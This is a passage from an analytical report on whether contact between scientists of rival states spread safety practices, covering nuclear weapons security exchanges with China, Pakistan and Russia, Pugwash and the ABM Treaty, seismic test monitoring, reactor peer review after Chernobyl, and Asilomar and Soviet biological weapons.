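In defending the exchanges, however, Hecker argues that Chinese scientists wanted to learn how Americans organised research more than they wanted particular secrets. Returnees brought home stricter experimental methods and a better understanding of how to check computer codes against experiments. China's weapons academy then apparently modelled its approach to maintaining weapons without nuclear tests on the American one. All this helped China build a better weapons laboratory without theft. The visits also gave the Americans less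 insight than they thought at the time. China carried out a nuclear test in October 1994, the same week Hecker's delegation was visiting the weapons academy, and he learned of it only later.

### What China adopted after the break

China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume it. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, required the Americans to say in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and that it had benefited both sides. Bush administration officials would accept the first statement but not the second, because the Cox Report had left the impression that only China had gained.

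Many people in China believed the accusations, and weapons scientists who had been national heroes found that even friends and relatives thought their designs were stolen.

The Americans mainly wanted to improve the security of Chinese weapons and materials, but Hu said that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. He was more interested in basic science, which he admitted would help China improve its research more cheaply. Hecker thought cooperation on basic science could lead to more sensitive work on safety, as it had in Russia. A critic of research ties could reasonably reply that the United States would have been giving China scientific capability in exchange for safety.

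Civilian cooperation recovered, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese experts improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. Chinese colleagues had at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism wasn't a problem in China. He says it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. This is consistent with the idea that people need repeated contact before they accept a demanding norm, but the approaching Olympics would also have made the argument more persuasive.

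In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre near Beijing that trains people in nuclear security. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how experts from Stanford also worked with Chinese institutions on nuclear terrorism and related dangers between 2014 and 2020. Rivalry has since stopped the official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts still meet unofficially, including at the centre in July 2026.

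It is much harder to say what changed at the weapons sites. Hecker writes that the Americans are unsure how much the defence complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. Later in the same account, he says he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. This is plausible, because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute that worked with the Americans. But he is guessing about sites he could no longer inspect, so his first statement is safer.

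Weapons scientists from China and Russia began working together in the early 1990s and were still in contact in 2020. In 1993 a Russian group went to China to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments, which are useful in developing nuclear weapons. Hecker concludes from open Russian sources that this cooperation was mainly about weapons science, not safety or security. China's contact with Russian scientists lasted much longer than its contact with American ones, but long contact will not do much for safety if the scientists mostly work on something else.

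### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of one of Pakistan's weapons. They considered sharing coded locks for the weapons but decided against it. The United States instead paid for more general help, such as training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites.

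Ding's theory fits this decision, because modern locks are complex and the two countries' weapons engineers had little contact. But there were other good reasons to refuse. The Nonproliferation Treaty was a much greater obstacle than in China's case, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. Regular meetings between engineers might have eased that fear but would not have changed the treaty.

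Pakistan has since said that its weapons have codes of its own design. Outsiders cannot check this claim. If it is true, the idea of a coded lock reached another country without American engineers helping to install one.

### Russia, 1994–2007

Russian and American weapons scientists came to know each other far better. Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. American laboratories then began working directly with Russian ones. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads. Other programmes helped Russia protect its uranium and plutonium.

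Russian sites adopted new methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and visiting American scientists could see some of them in use. This is the strongest case of adoption among the four. It is much less clear how far Russian engineers changed the warheads themselves, since neither country publishes such details.

Money probably mattered a great deal. Russia's weapons laboratories were short of funds, and the United States was willing to pay for improvements. A laboratory director who could not pay the guards had good reason to accept a foreign offer of better locks and alarms, whatever he thought of American safety norms. The scientists' contacts may have made the money more effective, because people who knew the sites could say what the sites needed.

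### How far each case got

| Case | What the United States shared | Main route | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of a coded lock | A public speech and informal meetings | Awareness; later adoption, but no proof of American influence |
| China, 1990–1999: coded locks | Nothing | None | None due to American help |
| China, 1990–1999: protection of nuclear material | Methods and training | Long visits, workshops and a demonstration | Adoption at civilian sites; unknown at weapons sites |
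| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | General security help, but no coded locks | Government aid | Pakistan says it adopted its own codes |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Methods for protecting material and information on warhead safety | Work between laboratories | Adoption at many sites; changes to warheads unknown |

None of the weapons programmes reached the highest level, at which outsiders can routinely check compliance. States keep the details of their weapons secret, partly because a rival who knew exactly how a lock worked might learn how to disable the weapon.

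### Does contact explain the difference?

Four cases are too few to test a theory with two conditions. Three of them involve complex technology, and the United States shared it in only one. Even if contact had no influence, there would be a one in three chance that the country with the closest contact was the one that received help. The fourth case is the only one that involves simple technology, so it can't show whether contact would have made a difference there.

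Politics could also explain both the contact and the sharing. American leaders in the 1990s wanted good relations with the new Russian government and feared that its weapons might go missing, so they had reason to send scientists to Russia and approve what the scientists wanted to share. Suspicion of China discouraged both contact and sharing. Hecker says he expected to find the same turmoil in China's nuclear programme as in Russia's but did not, so China's need for help was also less urgent.

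Another explanation is that the Americans had less to lose by helping Russia. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with only about 45 for China. Hecker says that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn. An engineer who accidentally reveals a detail of warhead design does less harm if the listener already knows it. This would make officials more willing to share complex technology with Russia than with China or Pakistan, even if American engineers had met their counterparts from each country equally often.

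The Chinese case offers some evidence that contact itself made sharing possible. The State Department approved laboratory exchanges in July 1994 partly in response to proposals from scientists who had got to know their Chinese counterparts over years of visits. Without those visits, officials might not have known what to approve. But officials still decided whether the work went ahead, chose its topics, and could end it whenever the politics changed.

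A better test would compare laboratories in the same country at the same time. China nearly offers such a test, because its civilian institute kept working with Americans while its weapons academy largely did not. If the civilian sites had improved much faster, that would suggest that contact helped. But the Americans could no longer observe the weapons sites, for the same reason they stopped working with them, so nobody outside China can make the comparison.

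### Could safer weapons encourage riskier policies?

A government that trusts its locks may take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as storing weapons fully assembled, stationing them closer to a border or keeping more of them ready to fire. In an invented example, a country keeps 10 weapons assembled, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of an unauthorised explosion. The total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. If locks reduce the chance for each weapon by 90 per cent, the total falls to 0.01 per cent. But if the government then feels safe enough to keep 200 weapons assembled, the total rises to 0.2 per cent, twice the original risk. The country would be worse off than before only if it kept more than ten times as many weapons assembled.

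The concern is most serious for a country that relies on keeping its weapons in pieces, as Pakistan was thought to do. A thief who took one part couldn't set off the weapon, so a lock would add little protection unless the government began to store complete weapons.

The evidence from the other countries suggests that governments change their policies mainly for reasons other than contact between scientists. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union began keeping warheads on its missiles in the second half of the 1960s because its new missiles could stay ready in silos. China is now building a larger force that it can use more quickly, decades after the United States refused to help it with locks. If China was going to do this anyway, the refusal may have left it with less secure weapons without keeping its arsenal small.

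## Did exchanges among physicists and engineers change policy on nuclear testing and reactor safety?

Some exchanges between rival states aimed to change beliefs and daily habits, not just to spread a device such as a coded lock for bombs. In the 1960s, American physicists tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely. In 1986, a private American group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. After the Chernobyl disaster that year, reactor operators from East and West began inspecting each other's plants. In each case, policy moved at least partly in the direction the participants wanted, but governments also had other reasons to change it.

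### The case against missile defence

In the early 1960s, both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists concluded that a large ABM system would be dangerous, even though it looks like a safety technology. A rival's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm the defence, which would speed up the arms race.

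Missile defences could also tempt a country to attack first in a crisis. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and either could destroy 850 of the other's on the ground in a surprise attack. The victim could still fire back 150, enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker has a defence that can stop 200 missiles, it might hope to escape retaliation. Each government would then worry that the other might attack first.

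The norm these physicists wanted to spread was therefore a strange one. Neither government should try to protect its whole country from nuclear missiles.

### How the argument reached Soviet scientists

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. In January 1964 the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper on missile defence to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Americans had also talked about coded locks at the conferences.

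The standard history of what happened next is *Unarmed forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. It uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that contacts like these sometimes played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* later examined his account of the missile-defence case claim by claim.

The best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation. He seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who knew him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. They may have overestimated how persuasive their side was, but the timing is consistent with their account. It also fits the idea that a contested norm needs repeated contact to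 spread, since one conference had not been enough to persuade him.

A smaller Soviet-American study group began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. A list of participants published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes Henry Kissinger, who later negotiated for President Nixon, and two senior Soviet physicists, Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, the two physicists helped change their government's position.

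The Soviet government decided who could attend Pugwash and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, mention critics who saw the Western scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. On this view, Soviet leaders chose scientists who would say what the leaders already wanted. Missile defence doesn't fit this view very well. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a new anti-ballistic missile system through Moscow, so a delegate who came home that year with doubts about such systems was not repeating official policy.

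### Did the scientists persuade the leaders?

Soviet scientists had good access to policymakers. Some knew the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or members of the commission on arms control, and others had superiors who did. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and Soviet leaders learned of the dispute. Yet Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed to the leaders directly.

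Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a document from the Soviet academy's archive dated September 1972, four months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. It comes from the papers of Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, and credits Pugwash with proposals that led to that treaty and five others, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Millionshchikov was assessing his own work, and the count of six treaties in fifteen years is suspiciously high. Better documents may not exist. Evangelista said in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

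Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives these officials a much larger part. In his account, an epistemic community of strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control inside the United States. The American government then adopted their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union through both scientific meetings and official talks.

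American officials began arguing against missile defences as early as the scientists did. According to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian institute that studies arms control, an American official made the case to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in January 1964, the month of the Udaipur conference. The Soviet government rejected it at first. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried again with the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Kosygin was evidently still unconvinced after three years of talks between scientists, or he did not want the Americans to know that the talks had convinced him.

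The treaty also appealed to Soviet leaders for reasons unrelated to crises. Adler mentions that they thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted to lock in equality between the two arsenals, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. They may also have decided that missile defence didn't work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Either doubts about the technology and the wish for an agreement were enough on their own, or leaders still had some hope for it and the scientists' argument made the difference.

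The American signature on the ABM Treaty is also weak proof that US leaders accepted the case against missile defence. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* recounts that when Nixon and Kissinger proposed a missile defence system in 1969, they wanted to keep a limited one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued several purposes in the treaty, including an advantage over the Soviet Union.

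### What the Soviet Union did afterwards

Each side's conduct after 1972 is better evidence of what it believed. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, reduced to one in 1974. Each side could check the other by satellite, so the norm had reached the highest level of uptake, compliance that outsiders can verify. But the Soviet Union did not comply fully. It built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, although the treaty required early-warning radars to be on a country's border and face outwards.

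Soviet scientists kept defending the argument against missile defence after the American government had lost interest in it. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars. A few months later, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed such defences. They recalled that American physicists had talked senior Soviet physicists out of missile defence in the late 1960s, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The federation replied that it had not. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the federation at the time, recalls the exchange in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013).

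The letter could have been a convenient way to oppose an American programme that the Soviet Union would struggle to match, but it is harder to explain why the same scientists also opposed their own country's programmes. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who led the group, ran a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences in 1983. The next year his colleagues urged the government to respond to Star Wars with cheap countermeasures rather than copy it. The Soviet government closed most of its equivalent programmes in the two years after September 1985. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, credits scientists with persuading Soviet leaders to play down missile defence in both the 1970s and the 1980s. The expense surely helped persuade them too, and an earlier Soviet review had already rejected orbiting interceptors as too expensive and too easy to attack.

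There is therefore good evidence that contact changed the scientists' beliefs. It plausibly also changed the leaders' decision in 1972, though the odds of that are perhaps no better than even.

### Seismometers at the Soviet test site

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 30 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. Its spokesmen argued that the Soviet Union had already finished testing its latest warheads while the United States still had new ones to test, and that nobody could verify a moratorium.

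In October Velikhov met von Hippel in Copenhagen and suggested that a private organisation might do the verifying. After a workshop in Moscow, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. It provided for three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban. By mid-July, American scientists had installed about a dozen seismic devices in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

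To monitor a test ban, seismologists must use records of ground movement to detect underground explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes, and locate them. They could already do some of this with seismometers outside the Soviet Union. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording made in Norway in 1979, during a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. Between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles per second, only the earthquake was visible. Between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles per second, where the earthquake was much weaker, the recording also showed the detonation of 500 tons of chemical explosive at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres from the station.

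That recording is strong evidence that the Soviet Union could not have carried on ordinary weapons tests in secret. It does not rule out hidden tests in large underground caverns, which reduce the shaking of the surrounding rock by a factor of up to about 70, so a five-kiloton test could look like one of about 70 tons. Nearby stations help detect such tests because they can pick up faint high-frequency waves that fade over long distances. In September 1987 American and Soviet seismologists set off three large chemical explosions in the region to learn how sensitive their stations were.

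### Had the Soviet Union been cheating?

American officials also accused the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. To check this, seismologists need to convert the size of a seismic wave into the size of an explosion. A common formula is

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the American site in Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the wave, so a bomb there produces a smaller signal than the same bomb in Kazakhstan. If *a* is 4.45 for Kazakhstan, a legal test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used a value 0.35 lower, which might suit Nevada, would estimate the same test at about 440 kilotons and report a serious violation.

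Early American estimates allowed too little for this difference. Explosions of known size near the Soviet site helped correct them, because seismologists could compare the true yield with the recorded seismic waves. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, conclude that the Soviet Union had been wrongly accused. Both were affiliated with the institute that provided the Soviet half of the team, but the geological evidence supports their conclusion.

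In 1988 the two governments ran their own test, the Joint Verification Experiment. American specialists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet specialists measured an American one in Nevada. The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield with a cable lowered into a hole close to the bomb, rather than with distant seismometers. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and technicians calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. Seismometers recorded the same explosions, so each side could compare the two methods.

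The official experiment tested how well the two countries could measure large, announced explosions, so it provided little evidence about small, hidden ones. It still had practical results. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for checking each other's tests, and the 1974 treaty finally came into force.

Visits also tested American claims about other Soviet weapons. In 1985 the Pentagon published an artist's impression of a laser missile-defence site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Velikhov got permission for Americans to inspect it in 1989. The most powerful laser they found produced 20 kilowatts, while the United States was testing a one-megawatt laser. One American weapons expert who saw the photographs called the Soviet lasers "toys". Such contact can calm an arms race by correcting exaggerated fears, as openness does in some of the race models.

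### Gorbachev's aims came first

Gorbachev stopped testing three months before Velikhov and von Hippel discussed monitoring, so he can't have got the idea from the monitoring project. Velikhov was already one of his advisers. According to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), an earlier Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had brought Velikhov into Politburo working groups. Gorbachev could have been using the Americans to advertise a policy he had already chosen.

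That explains why Gorbachev wanted a moratorium, but it doesn't explain as well why he let foreigners put instruments beside a nuclear test site. When Velikhov described the plan to the Politburo, many members objected to opening up without getting anything in return. Afterwards Gorbachev asked whether the work should go ahead. By his own account, Velikhov answered, "Sorry boss", and said the Americans had already arrived. If the story is true, though it has probably been embellished, the research tie changed what the Soviet Union was willing to let outsiders check. The objectors might have won if no group had been ready to move within weeks.

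American policy took longer to change. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a joint moratorium if the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its soil, but the Reagan and Bush administrations resisted. The United States held its last test before a moratorium in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The law that imposed the moratorium allowed up to 15 more tests for safety or reliability. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists discussed with the leaders of the weapons laboratories whether those tests were needed, and the energy secretary decided that they were not. The end of the Cold War probably did more to change American policy than the seismometers did, though the seismometers had removed one of the main objections.

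Evangelista points out that the prestige of science gave Soviet scientists privileged access to their leaders, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. He doubts that Chinese scientists have the same access, or that Chinese leaders could follow scientists' advice if the security establishment opposed it. Contacts between Americans and Chinese are also far more common than Soviet-American contacts were, so each meeting is less special.

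### How reactor operators inspect each other

In May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its main safety practice, peer review, came largely from the United States, where operators had set up a similar association after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

A team of experienced staff from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant. They watch control-room and repair work, interview the workers, and compare what they see with written standards. They then give the managers a confidential report on what the plant does well and badly, and reviewers later return to see what has changed. Such a visit is much closer to a wide bridge than to a chance meeting at a conference, because the plant's staff hear the same criticism from several people who do their job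 elsewhere.

Ding, who compared four American decisions in his study of nuclear safety technology, has also looked at industry associations. He told Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that funds this work, that operators have a strong incentive to help the weakest among them, because an accident at one plant damages the reputation of all. He also thinks a poorly run plant is more willing to share its safety data if only its peers will see them, so embarrassment among peers seems to work better here than public exposure.

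But Ding says secrecy makes the associations hard to study. The public can't see whether a plant fixed the faults its reviewers found. In the report's grading, peer review falls between adoption and compliance that outsiders can check, because the reviewers come from another company but the same industry.

The effect of peer reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is hard to measure because almost every commercial operator belongs to WANO, which leaves no good comparison group. Plants had fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns over the 1990s, but they also got better equipment and stricter regulators. A more convincing study would compare plants that had their first review early with similar plants that had it later. If shutdowns fell soon after each plant's review, and not at the same time everywhere, the reviews would explain some of the decline.

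Membership in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does not guarantee safety. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant. After the accident, it paid more attention to emergencies and to weaknesses in design.

### What Chernobyl did without the visits

The Chernobyl accident explains much of what changed in Soviet reactors, because it supplied a motive to fix a known fault. In 1983, Soviet engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, noticed that power could briefly rise when operators inserted the control rods to shut the reactor down. Chernobyl's reactors shared this design. The designers knew about the fault but did not fix it before the accident. After April 1986, Soviet engineers changed the rods, made emergency shutdown faster and altered the fuel.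 They started this work well before WANO existed.

Foreign governments also had influence. Lithuania agreed to close its Ignalina nuclear plant as a condition of joining the European Union, which gave those governments more leverage than other operators could have had by offering advice.

WANO's clearest contribution was to routines such as peer review. Soviet operators could redesign control rods without foreign help, but they could not have joined an international system of peer review alone. Chernobyl made operators willing to let competitors inspect their plants, and contact with American operators gave them a method that already worked. This is a reasonably good example of a safety practice spreading between rival states through professional ties, although it took the worst accident in the industry's history to start it.

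### China's record in nuclear power and aviation

Ding found that China often leads the world on safety measures in civil nuclear power and aviation, although many people would expect a poor record because it has no free press to expose officials who hide accidents. When America's Federal Aviation Administration was trying to help India improve its aviation safety, it held up China as a model.

The absence of a nuclear disaster would be weak evidence on its own. Suppose serious accidents happen once in every 5,000 years of reactor operation, and a country's reactors have run for a combined 600 years. The country would have an 89 per cent chance of a clean record, and still a 70 per cent chance if its reactors were three times as dangerous. Ding's broader measures are more informative because they include smaller faults, which happen often enough to count. Aviation has more data, but a good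 record there can still end, as it did in March 2022 when a China Eastern airliner crashed and killed all 132 people on board.

Professional contact is only one possible reason for this record. China bought its first large nuclear plant, at Daya Bay, from French and British suppliers, who brought training as well as machinery. China's reactors are mostly newer than America's, and its regulators can act abruptly. After Fukushima, the government stopped approving new plants while it checked existing ones. In aviation, Chinese airlines fly mainly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and an airline that wants to open routes to the United States needs a home regulator that meets international standards. An airline could therefore adopt every safety practice on that list to protect its business.

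China's incident reporting shows that a practice can spread without the norm that usually goes with it. American aviation encourages pilots and technicians to report mistakes and protects them when they do. In China, people feared punishment for reporting problems. In Ding's early interviews, people said the authorities responded by increasing the punishment for not reporting. He thinks this brought China to a similarly rigorous standard of reporting.

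Fear of punishment may work better for some incidents than for others. A pilot who lands too hard knows that the flight recorder will show it, so staying silent is risky. A technician who nearly fits the wrong part but notices in time may be the only witness, so fear of punishment gives them little reason to report it. A technician who has learned that reporting protects everyone might report it anyway.

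Comparing industries within China would help separate the causes. The chemical industry has the same government and press as aviation and nuclear power but a worse reputation for safety. In 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people. So political institutions alone can't explain the good record in aviation and nuclear power. Unlike chemical storage, those two industries have close ties to foreign professionals, but they also have foreign suppliers, stronger regulators and more to lose abroad from a single accident. Isolating the effect of professional ties would require comparing plants or airlines with the same suppliers and regulator but different amounts of contact with foreign colleagues.

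## Did cooperation in biology spread safe laboratory practice?

Biosafety means preventing laboratory accidents, such as a researcher catching a virus and taking it home, while biosecurity means preventing misuse, such as a government turning the virus into a weapon. Laboratories choose among four containment levels, from ordinary hygiene at level 1 to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits at level 4, depending on how dangerous an organism is.

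A state can adopt biosafety and ignore biosecurity, because a weapons laboratory has as much reason to contain germs as a vaccine laboratory does. In 1937 the deputy director of a Soviet army institute for biological weapons unknowingly infected himself with plague during a vaccine experiment. He then travelled to Moscow and infected two people there, and all three died. Officials then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away, as Zilinskas recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). The accident made them more careful without any advice from foreign colleagues, and the weapons work continued.

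### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two of the riskiest kinds of experiment. About 150 people, almost a third of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could safely resume.

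The biologists at Asilomar agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. They could use physical barriers, such as special rooms and cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that one group of virus specialists worked late on the second night and by morning had a design on paper for a safer carrier of foreign genes. Biologists could share this safety technology freely because, unlike sharing a modern warhead lock, doing so revealed no secrets.

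Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. By the summer of 1976 the NIH had turned it into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes.

The scientists acted before anyone had been hurt or any law required it, though they expected laws to follow. The evening before the vote, lawyers explained negligence and liability to them, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree on their own rules.

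Western Europeans already knew the argument well before Asilomar. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes several earlier meetings. In 1971 Berg explained his plans at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people debated the hazards until midnight. The following year, about fifty biologists from twelve countries discussed the subject near Basel. In May 1974 one of Berg's co-signatories told a workshop in Ghent what the letter would recommend, two months before it appeared. By the time of Asilomar, many of the same people had heard the case several times from different colleagues. Centola and Macy theorize that a burdensome norm needs this kind of repeated contact to spread.

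Europeans also influenced American practice through the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists that co-sponsored the conference and helped shape the American guidelines. EMBO pressed for consistent rules across Western Europe, partly to protect its members from losing ground by being careful while others were not. The Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann recalled hearing a suspicion that the Americans had collected their first results and were promoting a pause to keep others out.

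EMBO later helped to relax the American guidelines too, and a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg soon became obsolete. The norm hadn't necessarily failed. By 1977 biologists had good reasons to think their standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous, so they dropped precautions they no longer needed.

The Americans and Western Europeans were allies, though, and their governments weren't hiding weapons laboratories from each other.

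### Soviet scientists at Asilomar

Five Soviet scientists appear in the list of participants that Fredrickson reprints. A National Library of Medicine photograph shows the head of their delegation, A. A. Bayev, talking to another researcher. At the end of the conference, a spokesman for the group said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

Their government was already preparing to use the new biology for war. According to Zilinskas, Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a large new biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more useful to the military than natural ones. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* reports that in the same year it set up a secret council that brought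 together the defence ministry and the Academy of Sciences.

The Asilomar conference never asked the Soviet delegates to reject weapons, so their country's weapons work did not necessarily break a norm they had endorsed there. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organisers kept weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that the technology might be the most potent yet for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. Berg replaced this with a vaguer sentence saying that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available.

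A Soviet weapons laboratory could therefore have followed every rule from Asilomar. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clearer case of the Soviet Union endorsing a rule without complying with it. The treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Neither the treaty, which states organised, nor Asilomar, which scientists organised, gave outsiders a way to inspect a Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union broke the treaty for the rest of its existence, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

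It is unclear how much the five delegates knew. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises another article by Cobb, says that three of them hid links to the weapons programme and that they "played dumb" to make Soviet science look backward. The second claim is a little odd, because Zilinskas describes Soviet biology as far behind the West at the time, so they would have had no need to pretend.

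Two of the five delegates came from the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow. A later director of the institute named it among the main organisations that carried out a series of secret government decrees, beginning in 1973. This doesn't show that either delegate worked on weapons, because the weapons programme was more secret than the Soviet nuclear programme, and people in the same building could have known nothing about it.

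The origins of the programme give some reason to doubt that contact restrains a rival. Its main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. He reportedly said that the party would give no money for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted influence and funds for biology. If they were right, the programme arose partly from a wish to catch up with Western colleagues. Contact with those colleagues would have made the gap more obvious, although anyone who read foreign journals could see it too.

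Visits also failed to convince the Soviet side that the Americans had given up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and later complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. American officials had made this easier to believe in the late 1960s, when they secretly fed the Soviet Union false hints of a clandestine programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

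Petrovsky's complaint was self-serving, but it had some merit. A seismometer beside a test site can detect the next explosion, but visitors touring an empty laboratory can't tell what its former staff are doing elsewhere.

### The high-containment laboratory in Wuhan

The Wuhan Institute of Virology has China's first level 4 laboratory. China decided to build one in 2003, during the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. That April, French Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin visited China, and the two countries agreed to work together on controlling infections. Chinese builders and scientists then worked with the Jean Mérieux laboratory in Lyon. The project took 11 years, and they celebrated the end of construction in January 2015, according to Chen's *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*.

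The building was therefore a case of safety technology crossing a border. It also gave China a new capability, because Chinese virologists could not responsibly work with viruses such as Ebola without a level 4 laboratory. France could hardly have provided the protection without also making more dangerous research possible.

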